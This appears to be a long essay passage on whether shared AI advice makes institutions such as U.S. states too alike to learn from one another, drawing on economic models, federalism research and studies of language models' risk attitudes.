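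Institutions also have to respond to the incentive to differ, and their advisors may not help them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites coordination-game experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026). Human players made more varied choices when variety was rewarded, but the choices of language models remained as similar to one another as before.

Another reply is that a shared algorithm can include everyone's knowledge. An ensemble, for example, is a single algorithm that combines the estimates of several. In Peng and Garg's model, an ensemble could give each applicant the highest score that any firm's own evaluation gave them, and firms using it would then hire the same people as in the polyculture. If errors are normally distributed, the ensemble could do better by averaging the scores, because the average uses all of them instead of only the highest.

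Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors had one of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and candidates had their own preferences among firms. The ensemble hired the best people in every case, the polyculture came a close second, and the ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind. But an ensemble can take a lot of work. Copying a polyculture of hiring managers would require every manager's opinion of every candidate, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to buy an algorithm.

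### One record or several

These results concern the quality of a single round of choices, and they depend on firms competing for the same people. States do not compete for policies this way. If both firms in the three-candidate example could hire the same person, both would do better with the algorithm, because its first choice is worth 73.9 on average, compared with 71.4 for the first choice on their own lists. By this reasoning, fifty states should all take the most accurate advice available, so the case against sharing advice has to rest on what the states would fail to learn.

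In Hedden and Raghavan's model of exploration, as in Banihashem and colleagues' model, people arrive one after another, start from the same few early results, and greedily choose between two options with unknown probabilities of paying off. In the monoculture, everybody sees all earlier choices and payoffs, while in the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an outside observer pools all the results. If the better option does not have the higher average payoff, society has failed to learn.

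In simulations with 1,000 choices, the monoculture failed more often than the polyculture regardless of the amount of early evidence, and more groups reduced failures further. Hedden and Raghavan then proved that, given enough choices, the monoculture is more likely to fail whatever the two probabilities are.

The proof relies on the fact that a greedy group eventually settles on one option for good. Let p be the probability that it settles on the worse one. The monoculture is a single group, so it fails in the long run with probability p. If k groups split between the options, the observer gets unlimited results for both and can tell which is better. If all of them settle on the better option, the observer also gets the right answer. Society fails only if every group settles on the worse option, which has probability p^k.

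Shared early evidence makes the benefit smaller than this formula may suggest, because p depends on that evidence. Suppose the early results are misleading half the time, and p is 60% when they are and 10% when they aren't. The monoculture then fails 35% of the time. Five separate groups all fail about 3.9% of the time, which is much lower than 35% but well above the 0.5% expected if their failures were independent.

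In the model, the groups all use the same greedy rule and differ only in what they have seen. Fifty states using fifty different AI models would count as a monoculture if every model gave greedy advice from the same published evaluations. Buying advice from several companies does not by itself create separate records. Also, the theorem is about what the observer knows, and a group that has settled on the worse option keeps using it. Somebody therefore has to collect the separate records and persuade those groups to switch. For states, a federal research office could do this.

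When firms share a ranking of job candidates, most of them still have to hire people further down it, and they then learn how good those people are. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates to see whether this forced exploration makes up for sharing an algorithm. The monoculture firms all started with the same five results for each candidate, while each polyculture firm started with its own five. After each round, every firm learned how every hire turned out.

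The polyculture's firms still lost less from hiring the wrong people, and an observer with all the information could better identify the best candidates at the end. With an ensemble that started with all the firms' early results, losses were lower still, and the observer could identify the best candidates about as well as with the polyculture. States that read one another's evaluations but start with different beliefs about what works are more like the polyculture in this simulation than the isolated groups in the theorem.

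The ensemble's success may not carry over to policy. The firms tried different people without deliberately exploring, because they could not all hire the same ones. If states can all adopt the same policy, an ensemble that recommends whatever looks best is still greedy, though it starts with better evidence. Under the bound that Banihashem and colleagues proved for greedy agents, fifty times as much early evidence reduces the minimum risk of failure only about sevenfold when the two options are nearly equally good.

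Hedden and Raghavan see several reasons not to worry too much about their theorem. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show users some less promising results to learn about those results. Differences among users, or a few people who like risk, can also lead to exploration, and a shared algorithm can randomize or personalize its advice. They still think the theorem gives a strong reason to favor polyculture where anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do, and most policies fit that description.

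Competition can encourage variety even without a limit on how many competitors can choose the same thing. Hedden and Raghavan's examples are film awards, which would lose their audience if they all honored the same actor, and drug companies, which cannot all patent the same compound. A state has no such reason to avoid its neighbor's reading program, and may well prefer to use it, since teachers who move between the states would already know it.

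### Fifty states and one advisor

Suppose each of fifty states has a 5% chance of trying an unproven policy in a given year. Whether they decide separately or follow one advisor, an average of 2.5 states will try it. The chance that anybody tries it is very different in the two cases, as it also is if each state's chance is only 1%:

| | Each state has a 1% chance | Each state has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
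| Average number of states that try the policy | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one trial: one advisor for all | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one trial: five advisors with ten states each | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| Chance of at least one trial: fifty separate decisions | 39.5% | 92.3% |

Caution and correlation are therefore separate problems. Fifty very cautious states that decide separately are about eight times as likely to produce a trial as fifty bolder states that share an advisor. To match that chance, the shared advisor would have to recommend the policy 39.5% of the time. Because all fifty states would follow the same recommendation, an average of almost 20 would then adopt the policy. A few competing advisors would help, but even five would make a trial much less likely than fifty separate decisions would.

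Across 100 unproven policies, both arrangements produce an average of 250 trials. The shared advisor concentrates them on about five policies, each adopted by all fifty states. When states decide separately, they try about 92 policies, with two or three states trying each one. Fifty trials of one policy give a much more precise estimate than two or three, but they leave no state to serve as a comparison. Beyond some point, states learn less from another trial of the same policy than from a first trial of a different one.

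These figures assume that states without a shared advisor decide independently, but they don't. Governors read the same news and belong to the same two parties, so the true figure without AI is lower than 92%. The figures for the shared advisor also assume that it gives every state the same answer but decides afresh each year. With a 5% chance each year, a trial would be more likely than not within 14 years. An advisor that gives the same answer every year might never recommend one.

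Separate decisions are worse when a trial could do lasting harm outside the state that runs it. If 50 states decide independently and each is 95% likely to refrain, there is still a 92% chance that at least one does something dangerous. For such policies, a shared advisor that recommends against a trial in every state would be valuable.

### Why a cautious society should want variety

Even a society that dislikes risk has a reason to want its states to make different choices. If n states each get a result with variance s², and any two results have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

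s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

The first part in the brackets shrinks as the number of states grows, because good and bad luck cancel out, but the second part remains because it reflects luck the states share. With fifty states, the variance of the average is 0.02s² if r is 0, 0.314s² if r is 0.3, and the full s² if r is 1.

In the reading example, the cautious advisor deducted a quarter of the untested program's standard deviation of 12 from its average of 70, and so preferred the known program at 68. Suppose that there are fifty such untested programs, one for each state, and that a national government applies exactly the same penalty to the national average:

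| Correlation between states' results | Standard deviation of the national average | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 69.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 68.3 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 67.0 |

The national government would prefer fifty different untested programs to the known one as long as the correlation is below about 0.43. An equally cautious advisor that considers one state at a time would reject all fifty. The chance that the national average falls below 68 is 50% if all the states adopt the same untested program (a correlation of 1) and about 10% if they adopt fifty unrelated ones.

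The argument applies only to a government that cares about the national average or can compensate the states that lose, because a child in a state where the program fails is no better off when children elsewhere do well. In practice, there will not be fifty equally promising programs, and a recession would hit all of them together. Running an untested program in one state while the other forty-nine keep the old one would also produce very little national risk, and would be a more realistic way to start.

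The same formula describes errors in an ensemble. If fifty advisors make errors with a correlation of 0.3, averaging their estimates leaves 31% of the error variance, about as much as averaging three independent advisors would. Hedden and Raghavan note that human errors are correlated too. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much more correlated errors become when institutions start to use it.

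*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) provides some early evidence on this. The researchers trained models for different prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. Models trained on data about the same people were reliably more likely to fail the same individuals than models trained on separate samples. Building models on one shared general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how the researchers adapted it to each task. The general-purpose models they used were far simpler than current AI advisors, so the experiment mainly suggests that sharing components does not always make errors more alike.

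### Should states share their results more slowly?

If separate records help a society learn, perhaps states should talk to each other less. Researchers have studied this question with network models, in which each member sees only the results of the members connected to it. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who learn from their own experiments and those of their contacts. In some conditions, communities were more reliable when members saw fewer of one another's results, because early bad luck with a good theory did not lead everyone to abandon it. These communities also took longer to reach a conclusion. Zollman (2010) attributed the benefit to transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test them and then disappears.

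Lazer and Friedman (2007) reached a similar conclusion by simulating people searching for solutions to a problem. Groups whose members saw only their neighbors' solutions did better in the long run than groups in which everyone saw every solution. But when Mason and Watts (2012) ran an experiment with human participants on eight networks, the networks that spread information faster did better. In 16 contests on statistical modeling problems, however, groups with slow networks won every time.

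Simulation results are also mixed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limiting communication helps mainly when learning is hard, for example when the options are almost equally good or each scientist gathers little data. In easier conditions, sharing results does little harm and saves time. Learning whether a reading program works looks fairly easy, because a state can gather data from thousands of pupils. Learning about a policy such as a new pension rule is harder, because a state gets only one result in a decade.

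How members use what they see also matters. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both sets of results by changing the members' strategy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected ones do better when members copy whoever is doing best. An AI advisor that reads every state's results and tells all the states to adopt the most successful policy would most resemble a fully connected group that copies the best performer, and slower communication helps such a group.

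*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that members can work together on new solutions as well as copy old ones. In its simulations, groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone, but well-connected groups did best when members mainly collaborated. Groups that collaborated first and copied later found better solutions and then spread them to everyone. The review *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other mechanisms, including stubborn members, garbled messages and sparse networks, also help by keeping members' solutions different for longer.

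The disagreement over networks is therefore mostly about when to share results. Variety is useful while states are still finding out what works, but eventually somebody must compare their results and spread the best policy. Waiting also does harm, because if the new reading program works, pupils in the other 49 states miss out on 14 points each year that their states don't hear about it.

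## Do federal systems learn from policy variety?

The worry about shared AI advice rests on the assumption that institutions normally learn from one another's differences. Federal countries are the obvious place to check this, because their states have long set separate policies. Americans often call the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*.

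### The ice case

In 1925, Oklahoma declared the sale of ice a public business, like the supply of water, and required every seller to get a license. A state commission could refuse a newcomer if existing companies met local demand. The New State Ice Company had a license and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When a man named Liebmann bought land there and began building an ice plant without a license, the company sued to stop him.

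Six justices sided with Liebmann. They held that selling ice was an ordinary private business, like a grocer's, and that the law protected existing firms from competition. They also held that a state could not escape the Constitution by calling a law an experiment. Brandeis, joined by one other justice, would have let the law stand. He wrote during the Depression, when many people blamed unemployment on excess capacity and some wanted similar licenses in other industries. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows", Brandeis wrote, and he called the objections to it "obvious and grave". He thought a willing state could "serve as a laboratory" to find out, "without risk to the rest of the country".

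Brandeis argued that courts should let states experiment. He did not argue, as the slogan suggests, that states would often do so or that other states would draw the right lessons. He assumed that a failed trial would harm only the state that ran it, which is more plausible for ice licenses than for pollution or banking rules.

The ice law was not a good policy experiment either. It kept a newcomer out of the market, which left firms less room to experiment. By the time of the ruling, Arkansas had passed a similar law, and legislators in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas had introduced bills. But the lawyers in the case disagreed about what Oklahoma's experience had shown. The ice company's side argued that the industry had noticeably improved since 1925. Liebmann's side replied that the companies could have bought better machinery without the law. In the court's summary of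 their arguments, neither side compared Oklahoma with a state that had no such law.

The Supreme Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings have effectively replaced it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*. As a result, states now have much of the freedom Brandeis wanted for them.

### Why officials may prefer to copy

Elections may not reward the "courageous" state Brandeis wrote about. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) started the formal study of this problem. In her model, politicians gain or lose according to how well their policies perform compared with their neighbors' policies. A governor who tries something new and fails may lose the next election, while one who waits can copy a success with much less political risk. The opportunity to copy therefore reduces the number of policy trials.

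Evidence from welfare reform partly supports this. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann examined state reforms between 1978 and 2007. Governors who could not run again experimented more than those seeking re-election, and governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little. These results held after controlling for ideology, the state legislature and learning from other states. The finding on electoral support fits March's argument about competing organizations, because experimenting could lose a popular governor's lead, while an unpopular governor may need an unexpected success to win.

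Ambition for higher office could make governors less cautious, since a governor who wants to be president has to stand out. *Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin 2008) treats re-election and advancement as separate influences on whether officials choose high-variance policies. *Laboratories of Democracy*, a theoretical paper on politicians' careers, finds that local politicians introduce more diverse policies than national ones when an outstanding reputation is worth disproportionately more than a good one and outsiders have trouble seeing how officials make policy. The welfare evidence concerns re-election, so it does not settle how strong the motive to advance is, but it does suggest that many governors would be cautious even without an AI advisor.

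### One government or several?

Even if state officials are too cautious, a central government might not be any bolder. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, compares two regional governments with one central government that must choose the same policy for both regions. In each of two periods, a region can use a known policy or an untested one, so lessons from a trial in the first period can guide the choice in the second. The untested policy may suit one region better than the other, and its results in any period also depend on luck.

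Each regional government ignores what the other could learn from its trials, and may hope to learn from the other's trials. The central government takes this shared learning into account but cannot fit its policy to each region. The outcome therefore depends on how closely the two regions' results are correlated.

Suppose that the known policy is worth 0, and that the untested policy's lasting value has a standard deviation of 1 in each region. Luck has the same standard deviation, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Strumpf's formulas then imply how far below 0 the untested policy's expected value can be before governments refuse to try it:

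| Correlation between the regions | Central government tries it in both | One region tries it alone | Both regions choose to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

If two regions have nothing in common, separate governments are more willing than a central one to try a new policy, because each can keep the policy if it works at home and drop it if it doesn't. The central government is more willing if the policy would have almost the same results in both regions. With separate governments, one region may still run a trial in that case, but the other will usually prefer to watch. Strumpf found that adding more regions favors the central government further.

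This can reverse when regions have several untested policies to choose from. A region learns more by trying a new option than by repeating its neighbor's trial, so regions may choose different options on their own. The wish to learn from neighbors then produces variety, which Strumpf presents as a new basis for Brandeis's claim. An AI advisor that suggested the same untested policy to every region would remove that variety.

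In Strumpf's model, the central government can run only one experiment at a time because its policy must be uniform. He defends this assumption as realistic because regions may resist being given the less promising option and central policies in industrialized countries are almost always uniform. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that a central government can vary its policy by region. Wiseman and Owen (2018) describe US federal agencies that have designed and run rigorous experiments in agriculture, natural resources and education. Policy can therefore vary between places without independent states, but only if the central government is willing to vary it.

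### How trials can be too different

In Strumpf's basic model, regions choose only whether to try a given policy. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) also let regions choose which policy to try, and found that regions may choose policies that are too different from each other.

Their model has two districts that want different things. For example, one may want a health reform that relies on markets and the other a reform that redistributes more. Each district has an ideal position on a line between these extremes, and the districts act in three stages:

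1. Each district picks a position on the line for its policy.
2. Each decides whether to pay for a trial, which may discover how to make that policy work well.
3. After seeing both results, each adopts either its own policy or its neighbor's.

A district whose own trial fails can copy its neighbor's success, but it then has to live with a policy further from its ideal.

Suppose two districts have ideal policies 8 points apart, and each considers trying its own. A trial costs 30 and succeeds half the time, and success is worth 100. A district loses 0.2x² from a policy x points away from its ideal.

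If its neighbor is running a trial, a district gains from running its own in only two cases. A quarter of the time, its trial succeeds and the neighbor's fails, so it gains 100. Another quarter of the time, both succeed, and its trial saves it from copying a policy 8 points away, which is worth 12.8. The average gain is 28.2, slightly less than the cost of 30, so each district would prefer that the other run the trial.

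A district can get its neighbor to run a trial by making its own policy less attractive to copy. If both districts move their policies 2.25 points away from each other, the policies end up 12.5 points apart. Copying the neighbor's policy would then be worth 20 less to a district than using its own, instead of 12.8 less. The average gain from a trial rises to exactly 30, and both districts run one. But each has chosen a policy it likes less than its ideal, and a district whose trial fails gains less from copying its neighbor.

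The best plan for the two together would be the reverse. Each would move 2 points toward the middle, so that a success in either district would be more useful to the other. The formulas give the following results for three levels of disagreement:

| | Ideals 5 points apart | Ideals 8 points apart | Ideals 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best distance between the two trial policies | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
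| Distance the districts choose | 20 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Average result per district at the best distance | 44.1 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Average result at the distance they choose | 28.8 | 39.0 | 40.0 |

The districts that agree most run the most dissimilar trials, because they are the most tempted to rely on each other. But if they agree almost completely, keeping both trials going is no longer worth the distortion, and only one district runs a trial. With identical ideals, the average result is 35. The districts do best when their ideals are 10 points apart, since each then dislikes the other's policy enough to run its own trial without any distortion. If their ideals are more than about 22 points apart, neither would copy even a proven success, so being in the same federation makes no difference.

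More variety is therefore not always better. Trials 20 points apart are far less useful to the other district than trials 2.5 points apart. Probably few legislatures choose a policy they dislike just to make a neighboring state run its own trial, but even districts that simply try their favorite policies end up further apart than would be best for both, as the last column of the table shows.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is a central government that will later impose one of the two districts' policies on both. Each district then wants its own policy to be chosen, and a successful policy near the middle has the best chance. This can lead the districts to try more similar policies. It also makes them more willing to experiment if success is unlikely, but can make them less willing if success is likely, because even a successful district may have to give up its policy. Imposing one policy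 also does harm afterward, because a district may have to adopt its neighbor's policy although its own worked just as well. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that state laboratories nevertheless need guidance from a "clumsy central government."

These models disagree about whether similar districts learn more from each other. In *Laboratories of Democracy*, where politicians care about their reputations, local control produces more learning than national control only if districts are sufficiently alike. In Callander and Harstad's model, districts care about policy and would like others to do the testing, and this free-riding is worst among districts that are very alike. Which motive is stronger in practice is an empirical question.

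### How policies spread among American states

The most direct support for Brandeis comes from Volden's 2006 research on children's health insurance, which found that states copied successful programs. Callander and Harstad cite this research and stress that successes spread among similar states. They see this as a drawback, because a success that spreads only among similar states doesn't help the others.

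DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, cover a much wider range of policies. They collected adoption dates for 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, including 549 from a database built by political scientists and 53 that economists had evaluated in working papers. They left out Alaska and Hawaii because of patchy records.

Larger and richer states were no more likely than others to adopt new policies in the first year, although states with more urban residents were. California ranked first, but small Connecticut was also among the leaders, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. Since 1990, both Republican-voting and Democratic-voting states have been more likely to introduce policies that later spread among states that vote the same way. There was little other pattern, so new policies seem to start in many different kinds of states.

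Their spread is more predictable. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, DellaVigna and Kim measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would suggest. They did this separately for geography, demographics and the economy, presidential voting, and party control of the state government. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers estimated how strongly each kind of similarity predicted adoption in the following decades:

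| Similarity in | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.36 | | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Party control, for states where one party holds the governorship and both houses | inconsistent | inconsistent | 0.64 |

In the most recent decade, a state had an average 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year. That chance rises to about 7.4% if adoption among the state's neighbors goes from an ordinary level to an exceptionally high one, and to about 9.1% if the same happens among states controlled by the same party. Demographic and economic similarity had a smaller effect, which has changed little since the 1980s.

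DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change with an imaginary policy that starts in California. If it spread as policies did in the 1990s, it would move through the West and to some similar states elsewhere. In the 2010s, it would go to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and would be less likely than before to reach nearby Utah and Arizona.

Copying within a party might still be a form of learning, if states with similar voters want the same things. To check this, the researchers added survey data on voters' opinions and data on migration between states. The effect of similar presidential voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the effect of party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They also found that after 1990, when one party gained full control of a state, the state became about two percentage points more likely to adopt a policy associated with that party, relative to one associated with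 the other party. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

Republican-voting states were slower to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. The federal government had offered to pay the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% afterwards. By contrast, when the federal government first offered Medicaid in the 1960s, 37 states joined within two years, and a state's voting record did not predict when it joined.

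This evidence does not measure learning directly. DellaVigna and Kim did not know how well most of the policies worked, and they stress that most of their results describe patterns rather than causes. Among the policies that economists had evaluated, party politics had become more important in the spread of both those with good results and those with poor or mixed results. That is discouraging, but it does not prove that states ignore results, since good policies may still spread faster or further than bad ones within a party.

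The database also leaves out repeals, because they are rare. If states treated new laws as experiments, they would presumably repeal the ones that failed fairly often. States may instead amend failed laws or quietly stop enforcing them, but a low repeal rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that states act as policy laboratories.

Party-line copying can also leave the country with two very different sets of policies, each common to about half the states. Researchers cannot easily tell what the policies did, because the two groups of states also differ in income, religion, city size and much else. A few states that break with their own party may provide more evidence than two large, uniform groups.

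### China's trial sites

China has far less local independence than the United States, yet its central government has run hundreds of policy trials. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, describe these trials as among the most systematic in history. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments started by 98 central ministries and commissions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, also titled *Policy Experimentation in China*.

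An earlier version of *Policy Experimentation in China* found that more than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were more economically developed than average. The researchers attribute much of this imbalance to officials' incentives, which did not match the aim of learning what would work nationally. Local politicians also put extra effort into making trials succeed, but this effort did not continue when the policy went nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it interpreted the results.

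For example, suppose a policy costs 5 per person and brings benefits of 6 in richer counties and 2 in poorer ones, and the two groups have equal populations. The average benefit is 4, so the country should not adopt the policy everywhere. If three-quarters of the people in a trial live in richer counties, the average benefit in the trial is 5. If extra effort by officials adds another 1, the measured benefit rises to 6. The government then expects national adoption to bring a gain of 1 per person, but it brings a loss of 1.

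More trials of this kind would not help, because they would all be wrong in the same direction. A ministry that knew which counties were rich could correct for the choice of sites by giving more weight to results from the poorer counties. Extra effort is harder to correct for because ordinary statistics don't record it. The best protection against both problems is to choose sites at random and have regular staff run the program under normal conditions.

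China's record therefore shows that a country can try many policies and still learn the wrong things from them. People who worry about AI advice tend to treat too little policy variety and poor learning from that variety as one problem. Results from American states probably have a similar bias, because states choose for themselves whether to adopt a policy, and the first to do so are likely to be those that expect the most from it.

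### What the legal critics say

Legal scholars have raised other doubts about the laboratories argument. Livermore, in *The perils of experimentation*, distinguishes between two kinds of information that politicians can get from a state's policy. Deliberative information is about the policy's effects on people's welfare, while political information is about voters' ideological preferences, campaign techniques and which positions win elections. A trial can produce plenty of political information and little deliberative information, and politicians or interest groups can use the political information to push through policies that serve a narrow group.

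Livermore thinks political information can be beneficial as well as harmful. His two main examples are water and climate policy, and he finds little deliberative information in either. He sees a risk of harmful political information in water policy but a potential for beneficial political information in climate policy. For instance, a governor who wins re-election after passing a climate law shows politicians elsewhere that voters may accept one, even if nobody can measure the law's effect on the climate.

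Other critics accept that states produce many new policies but doubt that state officials devise them. State legislatures often have small budgets, short sessions and little expertise, so they rely on national organizations. Iowa Republicans changed the state's law on public-sector unions soon after winning full control of its government in 2016. Their bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that promotes model legislation. A second national network published briefs supporting the bill, and a third campaigned for it among voters.

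On this view, the organizations run the policy experiments and use the states as test sites. They promote the same policy wherever they have influence, whether or not it suits local conditions. DellaVigna and Kim likewise suggest that "copy-and-paste" bills may be one reason party-line adoption has grown. If this is right, many states already get advice from the same few organizations, and an AI advisor would partly replace one source of uniform advice with another.

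One reply is that a policy can produce evidence no matter who wrote it or why. An organization with a national staff can also supply research that a small legislature could never afford, so without these groups there might be fewer new policies to study. That answers the complaint about motives, but organizations still try their policies where they have political allies, much as Chinese officials ran theirs in richer areas, and the results may not carry over to other states.

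Another reply is to change federal systems so that they learn more from local variety. Sabel and Simon, in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, favor giving local agencies broad discretion while a central government measures their performance and revises its standards as it learns. This keeps the variety and gives the central government a reason to compare results. It also depends on central officials being interested in what works, and they may not be when a rival party runs the local government.

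### When does variety teach?

A state can learn from another state's policy only if the two settings are comparable, the measurements are good enough to separate the policy's effects from those of other changes, and an official reads the results and is willing to act on them.

States learn more from policies tried in settings like their own, which helps explain why neighbors and otherwise similar states copy each other. But Strumpf's model and Callander and Harstad's both imply that very similar states are tempted to wait for each other to experiment, so the best evidence may come from states that face the same problem but disagree somewhat about the solution. Party-line adoption makes such evidence scarcer, because it leaves few states that are alike in most ways but differ in the policy.

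Some policies are easier to evaluate than others. The lawyers in the ice case had only a general impression that service had improved, but a state can count how many children have health insurance before and after a new program and compare the change with that in other states. DellaVigna and Kim's search gives a rough idea of how often economists make such comparisons. Among 11,316 working papers published by the National Bureau of Economic Research between 2012 and 2021, they found 170 that used differences between state policies. They dropped the papers that did not fit their analysis, including those on policies that a state does not simply adopt or reject, which left 91. The papers with usable adoption dates covered 53 policies, while the main database of state policies has over 700. Other researchers and state agencies also evaluate policies, so the true number of evaluated policies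 is higher, but many laws probably never receive a careful evaluation.

State officials pay attention to other states. Strumpf cites surveys in which legislators reported evaluating other states' policies before proposing their own, and administrators reported frequent contact with their counterparts. The National Governors Association has run a center to share successful practices. But officials do not always consider how well a policy worked before copying it. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) lists imitation, along with learning and competition, as a reason policies spread. It gives cannabis and voter identification laws as examples of policies that states may adopt because their fellow partisans did.

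*Broken Experimentation, Sham Evidence-Based Policy* recommends making research reports transparent and having officials commit in advance to how they will act on the results. For example, a state might announce that it will expand a reading program if scores rise by three points and end it if they don't. This makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result later, though a legislature can still break its promise.

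Nobody appears to have counted how often all these conditions hold together. They seem to have held for children's health insurance, at least among similar states. For most state laws, repeals are rare and parties have become more influential, which suggests that the conditions hold only occasionally, and probably less often since 2000 than before. In China, the central government read the results of hundreds of trials, but the trial sites were usually unlike the rest of the country. If AI advice makes states more alike, much of the variety that disappears may be variety nobody was learning from.

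But even occasional learning can be valuable. In the earlier example of a new policy that yields either 70 or 44, a trial was worth running even if only one state in ten could use the result. Misleading results are a bigger danger than unused ones, which do other states no harm. A biased trial can persuade every other state to adopt a policy that worked only because rich counties and unusually diligent officials tried it first.

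## Do current AI advisors penalize variance?

AI models that answer immediately are often cautious about gambles, while models trained to reason step by step mostly choose the option with the best average outcome, at least when they are given the odds. But a model's choices between gambles may be a poor guide to the policy advice it would give a state agency. In a detailed test of financial advice, two models were moderately risk-averse but still recommended more risk than most of their clients were taking.

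### How researchers measure a model's caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tasks that economists use to measure people's attitudes to risk, and repeated each task 100 times. In two of the tasks, the model describes itself, either by calling itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving or by rating its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the other three, it makes a choice:

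- The model has $10 and can bet any part of it. A bet has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar earns 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent would bet all ten.
- The model picks one of six coin flips. The safest always pays 28. The next four average 30, 32, 34 and 36, with more spread each time, and the last also averages 36 but has the most spread of all.
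- The model divides money between a stock fund that returns 9.08% a year on average and government bonds that return 4.25% with much less spread.

The coin flips come closest to measuring a variance penalty. An agent that deducts a fixed amount per unit of variance picks the fourth flip if that amount is between about 0.008 and 0.011, and the second flip if it is between about 0.019 and 0.056.

Of the 50 models, many were strongly risk-averse, some were close to neutral and a few were risk-seeking. In the betting task, some models staked everything and others almost nothing. The models that took the most risk with small sums also tended to take the most with sums 10 or 100 times larger. Models that described themselves as risk-averse generally chose more cautiously, although the link was not clear in every task.

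Two features of the tests limit what they can predict about advice today. Most of the 50 models were openly available ones that the researchers had collected by January 2025, and many of these were small. The researchers also asked only for the answer and avoided prompts that encourage a model to reason first, because reasoning might change its preferences. An agency that asks for advice would normally want the reasoning as well.

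### Does ethical training make models cautious?

Developers align models by training them to be harmless, helpful and honest. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that models with better safety ratings tended to take fewer risks. Safety accounted for only about 9% of the differences in risk-taking between models, and the link might have had another cause, such as model size. They therefore changed the ethical training of individual models and measured each model's attitude to risk before and after.

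The training material was small, at 178 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. For instance, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the good answer declines to help. The researchers concentrated on Mistral-7B, a small French model with little earlier ethical training. Before the extra training, it got about half of the ethics questions right, and afterward nearly all of them. Its attitude to risk changed as well:

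| Task | Risk-neutral choice | Original Mistral | After training on all three principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Coin flip chosen (1 is safest, 6 riskiest) | 5 or 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share in the stock fund (0 to 10) | 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the coin-flip task, the average choice moved from about the fourth flip to the second, so the implied variance penalty roughly doubled or more. Training on only the helpfulness questions or only the honesty questions also made the model call itself risk-averse every time, even though the word "risk" appeared only in some of the harmlessness questions.

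The researchers then repeated the experiment with four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared the change in each model's ethics score with the change in its choices. A ten-percentage-point rise in the ethics score was associated with a drop in risk-taking of 2% to 8% of the scale, depending on the task. In the betting task, that meant betting about 81 cents less out of $10.

That estimate depends on only five models, and asking each one 500 times only makes that model's average more precise. Mistral's ethics score rose by about 47 points, while GPT-4o already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly and hardly changed in either respect. Much of the estimate therefore comes from models that started with low scores. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the training's ethical content from the effect of the training itself. A control group of models trained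 on 178 harmless questions, for example about cooking, would help separate the two.

The full training seems to have made Mistral less responsive to instructions as well as more cautious. When the researchers told the fully trained version to be risk-loving, it still bet nothing. They take this as evidence that alignment causes a lasting caution that instructions cannot easily override. But in the stock-fund task, the same version hardly responded to the instruction, investing 3.92 when told to love risk, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to avoid risk. The version trained only on harmlessness responded very well, betting $9.00 when told to love risk and 10 cents when told to avoid it. The full training also cut Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, which the researchers think may have made it more pessimistic.

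### From bets to forecasts

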